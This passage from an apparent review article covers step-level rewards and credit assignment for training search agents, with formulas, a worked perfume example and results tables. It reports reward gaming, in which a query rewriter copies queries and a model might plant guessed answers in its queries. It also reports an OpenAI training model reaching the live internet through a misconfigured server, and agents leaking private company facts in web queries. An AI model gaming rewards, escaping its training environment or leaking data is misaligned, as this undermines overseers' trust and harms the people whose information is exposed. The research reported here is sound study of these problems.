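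ZeroSearch, another Alibaba project, replaced the search engine with a simulator, a language model that Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained to write documents in response to the policy's queries. They gave the simulator each question and its correct answer so that it could write useful documents about facts it might not have learned. It could also write misleading documents, and the researchers increased the share of these during training so that the policy had to become more selective. They reported that a simulator with 7 billion parameters trained the policy about as well as a real search engine, and that one with 14 billion did better. This method works for questions with short, known answers, but invented documents give the policy no experience of real websites or of judging which ones to trust.

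*LiteResearcher* (2026) proposes a compromise, a virtual web that copies the structure of the real one but runs in isolation. It argues that noise and instability on the live web are the main obstacle to larger-scale training. A stored copy of real pages preserves the contradictions and poor organization that a simulator might remove. However, it cannot return a page that nobody saved, so a policy may get no credit for an unusual and effective query.

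Safety was another reason to leave the live web. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got online through a badly configured server, and the company paused its most advanced training for 11 days. *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's most advanced models now search and browse a cached copy of the web during training. OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, and said the rule would remain until it had better safeguards. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed training without live internet access as one of the company's safeguards. WebGPT's researchers had raised a similar concern in 2021. The decision is not evidence that models learn to search better from a cached copy.

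## 2025 to 2026: The return of rewards for single search steps

Synthetic questions and rubrics changed what search agents practiced on and how developers graded them, but most agents still received one reward at the end of each attempt. In October 2026, *KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still described a binary final reward as the usual signal. By then, a growing number of researchers had added a second training signal during the attempt. They argued that a final reward cannot distinguish useful queries from useless ones, and some found that it can teach a model to stop searching.

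### How a final reward can discourage searching

In *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in a 3-billion-parameter model they trained with Search-R1's method. They looked at the searches leading up to the first passage that contained the correct answer. Between 38% and 51% of the text in these searches came from attempts that went on to answer wrongly, so training penalized searches that had worked. Training also made the opposite error, since between 33% and 40% of the text it reinforced was redundant searching or came from attempts that never found the answer.

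Correct guesses make this worse. For a group of $n$ attempts at one question, Liu and colleagues prove that

$$\sum_{i:\,H_i=1} A_i = \frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)}{\sigma}\,\Delta$$

Here $H_i$ is 1 if attempt $i$ retrieved a passage containing the answer, and $p_H$ is the share of attempts that did. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. $\Delta$ is the accuracy of the attempts that found such a passage minus the accuracy of those that did not. The sum is only a rough guide to the update, which also depends on how each token's probability responds to a change in the parameters.

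Of the five attempts at the perfume question, attempts 1 to 3 found the passage on McComb, and two of those three answered correctly. Attempts 4 and 5 both answered incorrectly, so $\Delta$ is 2/3 and the first three attempts have a total advantage of 1.63. If attempt 5, which did not search, had remembered the right answer instead of guessing Houston, $\Delta$ would fall to 1/6 and the total to 0.41. If attempt 4 had guessed correctly as well, the total would be −1, and the update would on balance discourage the attempts that found the evidence.

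Training with the final reward raised the model's exact match score on Bamboogle from 12.0% to 28.0%. But the share of its correct answers supported by retrieved evidence fell from 84.0% to 42.9% on Bamboogle and from 88.3% to 71.8% on MuSiQue. Averaged over seven datasets, the share rose slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MultiAgent-OPD*, saw searching disappear completely. They trained a team in which a leader divides up the question, searchers look things up and write reports, and an answerer gives the final answer. One 4-billion-parameter model plays every role. In one version, the searchers learned only from whether the team's final answer matched the reference. The table shows this version's progress on 1,000 development questions, in percent.

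| Training step | Attempts with no search | Attempts with a final answer | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.2 | 64.8 | 27.0 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 78.8 | 30.9 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 49.9 | 26.0 |
| 400 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 21.8 |
| 500 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 19.2 |

Between steps 300 and 400, the share of attempts with no search rose from 0.5% to 100%, even though the leader kept a small bonus for search activity. Exact match fell from 26.0% to 21.8% over the same steps. The final model made no searches in 20,000 test attempts, but its searchers still wrote reports in 99.5% of them. It averaged 17.8% on seven datasets, compared with 28.6% for the same team before any training.

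Sun and colleagues conclude that the final reward did not sustain searching in this setup, but caution that they did not isolate the effect of each training choice. Based on the table, one possible cause is that half of the attempts at step 300 ended without an answer, so the team could finish more often by skipping the search. About 52% of the finished attempts were correct at step 300, compared with 22% at step 400.

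A simpler system with one searcher and one answerer did not collapse, and it averaged 36.1%. Correct answers made up 90% of its searcher's reward, and a bonus for searching made up the other 10%. The researchers then used this trained model as a teacher for the larger team's searchers. Each token's advantage was proportional to the log of the ratio between the teacher's probability for that token and the searcher's, so the searchers got feedback on every token of a query, even in failed attempts. The team then averaged 38.7%, compared with 29.5% when the teacher was untrained.

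### Rewards for finding known documents

Another way to credit a search is to check whether it returned a document that the question requires. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, used questions from MuSiQue, whose supporting documents are known. Each search earns a gain $G_t$ minus a penalty $P_t$ for repetition:

$$r_t = G_t - P_t, \qquad G_t = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max(0,\, c_{i,t} - m_{i,t})$$

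There are $n$ required documents. For document $i$, $c_{i,t}$ measures the closest match among the results of search $t$, and $m_{i,t}$ measures the closest match from any earlier search. Closeness depends on shared words, with rare words counting for more. $P_t$ is the fraction of the results of search $t$ that the model has already seen.

The perfume question requires one document about Curious and one about Spears's birthplace. If the first search returns a passage that matches the Curious document at 0.8 and the birthplace document at 0.1, the reward for that search is $(0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45$. If the second search raises the match with the birthplace document to 0.9, its reward is $(0.9 - 0.1)/2 = 0.40$. If the redundant third search returns three passages, one of them a repeat and none a closer match, its reward is −0.33.

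The gain term resembles the recall reward that Nogueira and Cho used in 2017. Their rewriter usually took one action, so the reward for the query was also the reward for the whole attempt. StepSearch rewards each search only for what it adds to earlier searches, and rewards the answer separately using F1. Wang and colleagues also gave a bonus when the model's queries shared words with reference queries, which they had derived from the questions with help from GPT-4o.

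In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to much longer attempts. Their agent answers chains of questions that draw on a company's private documents and the web, often using more than 30 model calls. Rewarding only the outcome made training unstable, and they suspected that this spread credit over text that had not contributed to the answer. They instead rewarded two kinds of decision separately.

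| Decision | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a search | Finds the required document | 1.25 |
| | Stops, because an earlier search found it | 1.00 |
| | Searches the right collection but misses the document | 0.25 |
| | Anything else | 0 |
| Choosing what to read | Picks the required document | 1.00 |
| | Picks only other documents | 0 |
| Either | Output that the program cannot parse | −1 |

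Training compares a decision only with others made in the same situation, at the same point in the chain. It ignores choices about what to read when the required document is not among the results, because no choice could be right. The share of chains that a 4-billion-parameter model answered entirely correctly rose from 48.7% before this training to 59.3% after it. This comparison does not show how much better these rewards are than a well-tuned final reward.

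### Redistributing the credit from a final reward

Additional rewards can pull a policy away from answering correctly. Xu et al. and Liu et al. therefore left the final reward alone and changed how strongly it affects each step.

In STAMP, Xu and colleagues pair every training question with an evidence graph of the relevant people, places and things and the facts connecting them. Some of these entities are hidden, meaning the question does not name them. The perfume question names Curious but not Spears or McComb. After each attempt, GPT-5.1 checks whether the pages cited in the answer support each hidden entity and each connecting fact. Only the action that first brought up a supporting page receives credit for it.

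Each supported entity or fact is worth 0.03, shared among the pages that support it. The total credit for a step, $c_t$, cannot exceed 0.10, and it changes the attempt's advantage $A_i$ as follows:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i\,\big(1 + \text{sign}(A_i)\, c_t\big)$$

In a successful attempt, a step that found evidence gets more credit than the others. In a failed attempt, it gets less blame, but never credit. The researchers chose to focus on evidence after seeing that finding it was closely linked to success. Their agents answered correctly in 18.0% of attempts where they found none of the target evidence, 30.8% where they found only entities, and 69.1% where they also verified a connecting fact.

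Grounded Credit Assignment, the method of Liu and colleagues, needs only the reference answer. A program looks for the answer's text in the search results and separates the searches up to the first match from any later ones. It then adjusts each token's advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i + 0.2\,|A_i|\, s\, c_t, \qquad 0 \le c_t \le 0.5$$

The coefficient $s$ differs between parts of an attempt. When a model finds the answer but responds incorrectly, $s$ is 0.5 for the searches up to the first match, −0.2 for later searches and −1 for the response. A correct answer that ignored available evidence gets a small negative coefficient. The factor $c_t$ concentrates credit on tokens the model was unsure about and blame on tokens it was confident about. With these settings, no token's advantage can change by more than 10%.

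Attempt 3 at the perfume question shows the effect. It found both passages but left the state out of its answer. If the answer cites both pages, and each page is the only support for one hidden entity and one connecting fact, STAMP gives each search a credit of 0.06. For Grounded Credit Assignment, the table uses the largest possible adjustments.

| Method | Search for the perfume | Search for the birthplace | Final answer |
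|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward only | −0.82 | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| STAMP | −0.77 | −0.77 | −0.82 |
| Grounded Credit Assignment | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.90 |

These changes are small, but they always favor the useful searches, so they add up across attempts, while the outcome credit partly cancels. In the version of the example where attempt 5 guesses correctly, the useful searches in attempts 1 to 3 have a combined advantage of 0.41. Grounded Credit Assignment could raise this by about a third, to 0.55. Neither method helps when all the attempts earn the same reward.

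### An early negative result

The first careful test of a retrieval reward for this kind of agent was discouraging. In their 2025 follow-up to Search-R1, Jin and colleagues added a retrieval reward to the format reward that had helped most of their base models. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a correct answer in the right format earned 1, and a wrong one earned 0.4, or 0.5 if the reference answer appeared in the retrieved passages. The table gives average exact match over seven datasets, in percent.

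| Base model and algorithm | Without retrieval reward | With retrieval reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7 billion, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Larger retrieval rewards made the results worse. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the final reward, since finding the right passage makes a correct answer more likely, and that matching the answer's text may constrain the search too much. The retrieval reward may also have weakened the incentive to answer correctly, because it reduced the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.5. It applied to the whole attempt rather than to the search that found the passage.

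### Where the credit goes

*Beyond Outcome Rewards*, from October 2026, tests whether that last point matters. Its researchers, at the University of Edinburgh and Huawei, trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 14,000 synthetic questions, using GRPO with five attempts per question. They kept the training budget and search engine the same and compared three signals:

- *Coverage* is the share of the sub-questions for which the model has retrieved the supporting passages.
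- *Coverage with dependencies* counts a sub-question only once the model has also found the evidence for the earlier ones it depends on.
- *Answer match* is 1 once the reference answer appears in any retrieved document.

One question was which dynasty the father of the monarch who ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174 belonged to. A search returned passages identifying the monarch as Naratheinkha and describing Narathu as a king of the Pagan dynasty, but none showing that Narathu was Naratheinkha's father. The search had found two of the three facts needed, so coverage was 2/3. With dependencies it was 1/3, because the dynasty earned no credit until the father was identified. A later search that identified him would earn credit for both facts.

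The researchers added each signal in two ways. In one, a quarter of the total retrieval progress went into the reward for the whole attempt. In the other, they left that reward alone and adjusted only the words of the query that had made the progress:

$$A_{\text{query}} = A_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5\,\frac{L}{|Q|}\,\ell$$

Here $\ell$ measures how much a search added relative to other attempts at the same step, so it is positive for an above-average search and negative for a below-average one. $L$ is the length of the whole search command, and $|Q|$ is the length of the query inside it.

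In the perfume example, suppose the first search in attempts 1 to 4 found the passage about Curious. The results are equally good, so $\ell$ is zero. In the second search, attempts 1 to 3 found the birthplace, while attempt 4 found only the page about Spears's hometown. $\ell$ is then 0.5 for each of the first three and −1.5 for attempt 4. If the query made up the whole command, the advantage of the second query would rise from −0.82 to −0.57 in attempt 3 and fall to −1.57 in attempt 4. Unlike STAMP, this method can turn a negative advantage into a positive one, and it works even when every attempt earns the same final reward.

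With the final reward alone, the model averaged an F1 of 51.25 on seven datasets. Adding coverage to the reward for the whole attempt raised the average to 52.64, while using it to credit individual queries raised it to 54.34. For coverage with dependencies, the corresponding scores were 52.82 and 52.96. Crediting queries by coverage helped more on multi-hop questions, where the gain was 4.81 points.

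The researchers also shuffled the credits among attempts at the same question, so a query often received credit for another's results. The coverage score fell from 54.34 to 52.22. With answer match, shuffling lowered the score by 3.12 points and left the model slightly worse than one trained with the final reward alone. This is good evidence that the benefit came largely from crediting the right search. Groups in which every attempt had the same final reward were not the main source of the benefit, since leaving them out of the coverage credit lowered the score by only 0.32 points.

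The model trained with query-level coverage found more of the evidence, 32.0% on average compared with 27.5%, while making almost the same number of searches. But at a given level of coverage it did not consistently answer better, so the signal seems to have improved the model's ability to find evidence without improving its ability to use it.

These results only partly explain the negative finding of 2025. Adding answer match to the whole attempt's reward also helped slightly here, whereas a similar reward had usually hurt in 2025. But the earlier reward applied only to wrong answers, and the earlier experiments used base models and different training questions. Another result does support the idea that placement matters. When Xu and colleagues rewarded whole attempts for the number of hidden entities found, their model scored 15.9% on BrowseComp, compared with 18.9% when the reward was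 based only on the answer.

### How large the gains are

Most of the other studies also report improvements over a final reward. The table's scores are percentages of correct answers, and BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Final reward | With step-level signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion, base | Four multi-hop sets | 19.4 | 29.4 |
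| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | BrowseComp | 18.9 | 20.9 |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | BrowseComp-ZH | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion, instruction-tuned | Seven question sets | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3, 30 billion | Seven question sets | 46.3 | 52.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen3, 8 billion | BrowseComp-ZH | 32.9 | 38.8 |

StepSearch reports the largest gain, but from the weakest comparison. It was trained on MuSiQue, one of the four test sets, while the Search-R1 model it was compared with was trained on other data. StepSearch also enforced the correct format, and in the 2025 follow-up study, a format reward alone brought the same base model to 30.8% on these four sets, slightly above StepSearch's 29.4%.

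The STAMP comparison used the same starting model, questions and tools, but the gain depends on the settings. Xu and colleagues tried four other values for the size of the credit and its limit, and three of them scored below the plain final reward on BrowseComp. They report these trials on the same benchmarks, so the chosen settings may make the method look better than it would on new questions.

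Liu and colleagues repeated their training three times, and their gains are much larger than the variation between runs. In the smaller model, the share of correct answers that were supported by retrieved evidence rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. That measure is close to what the method trains for, since both depend on whether the answer's text appears in the search results. An earlier step-level method, GiGPO, scored only 1.0 point lower on average and did far better on Bamboogle, with 64.1% against 39.2%.

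GiGPO compares actions that different attempts took from the same state. Chen and colleagues object that two web searches rarely pass through the same pages, even when they learn the same facts. KnowGPO therefore breaks each question into a list of facts and uses another model to check which ones an attempt has established. It treats attempts that have established the same facts as being in the same state. Each step is rewarded for the number of new facts it establishes, compared with other steps that started from the same facts. On BrowseComp-ZH, GiGPO scored 37.3%, close to KnowGPO's 38.8%. IGPO, which rewards a step for making the model more confident in the correct answer, scored 32.2%, slightly below training with the final reward alone.

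### What these signals require and how they fail

Most of these methods need information that an ordinary question and answer do not provide. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* needs the supporting passages for every sub-question, and STAMP and KnowGPO need a list of facts and a capable model to check them. Synthetic questions make this information easier to get, because a program that builds a question from a graph already has the intermediate facts, but questions from real users come without such a graph.

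Some researchers have tried to avoid the extra labels. *IG-Search* (2026) measures how much more confident the model is in the reference answer after reading the retrieved documents than after reading random ones. *SubSearch* (2026) derives its rewards from the model's own state, without an outside judge. These signals take fewer resources to produce, but Chen and colleagues warn that a model's confidence is unreliable when its context is long and full of irrelevant text.

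A list of required documents can also penalize a good search. If the reference for Spears's birthplace is her biography, StepSearch may give little credit to a model that finds the fact in an article about McComb. STAMP accepts any cited page that supports the fact, but its graph can still leave out a valid route. Wang and colleagues added StepSearch's penalty for repeated results because repeated confirmatory searches wasted the budget and increased invented claims, but on the open web, it can be sensible to check a doubtful claim again.

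Models can also exploit step-level rewards. *SAGE* (2025) describes a query rewriter rewarded for the quality of its search results. The search engine already handled the original queries so well that the rewriter quickly learned to earn a high reward by copying them, so the researchers added a penalty for exact copies. Rewards based on answer match have a different weakness, because the answer's text can appear in an unrelated passage. A model could also guess an answer and put it in the query, which would tend to bring up pages containing that text.

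The limits in STAMP and Grounded Credit Assignment reduce the damage from such errors. Without a limit, STAMP scored 16.3% on BrowseComp, lower than training with the plain final reward. A version of Grounded Credit Assignment without a limit collapsed within 145 training steps as the model's word choices became increasingly random.

A reward for finding documents can also encourage an agent to reveal private information in its queries. Gurung and colleagues had a second model read only their agent's web queries and try to infer private facts about the company. In one example, the agent searched twice for the 2020 traffic growth of a retailer called Lee's Market, then sent a query containing the figure 15%. An observer could work out the company's growth from these queries. Training with the document rewards increased the share of attempts that leaked private information from 34.0% to 51.8%,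 as the agent sent more web queries.

The researchers then trained another model to estimate how much each batch of queries would reveal, alone and together with earlier ones, and subtracted a penalty from the planning reward. Leakage fell to 6.5%, while the agent still answered 58.1% of the chains correctly. It sent more web queries than the untrained model but named the company in 16.8% of them, down from 42.9%.
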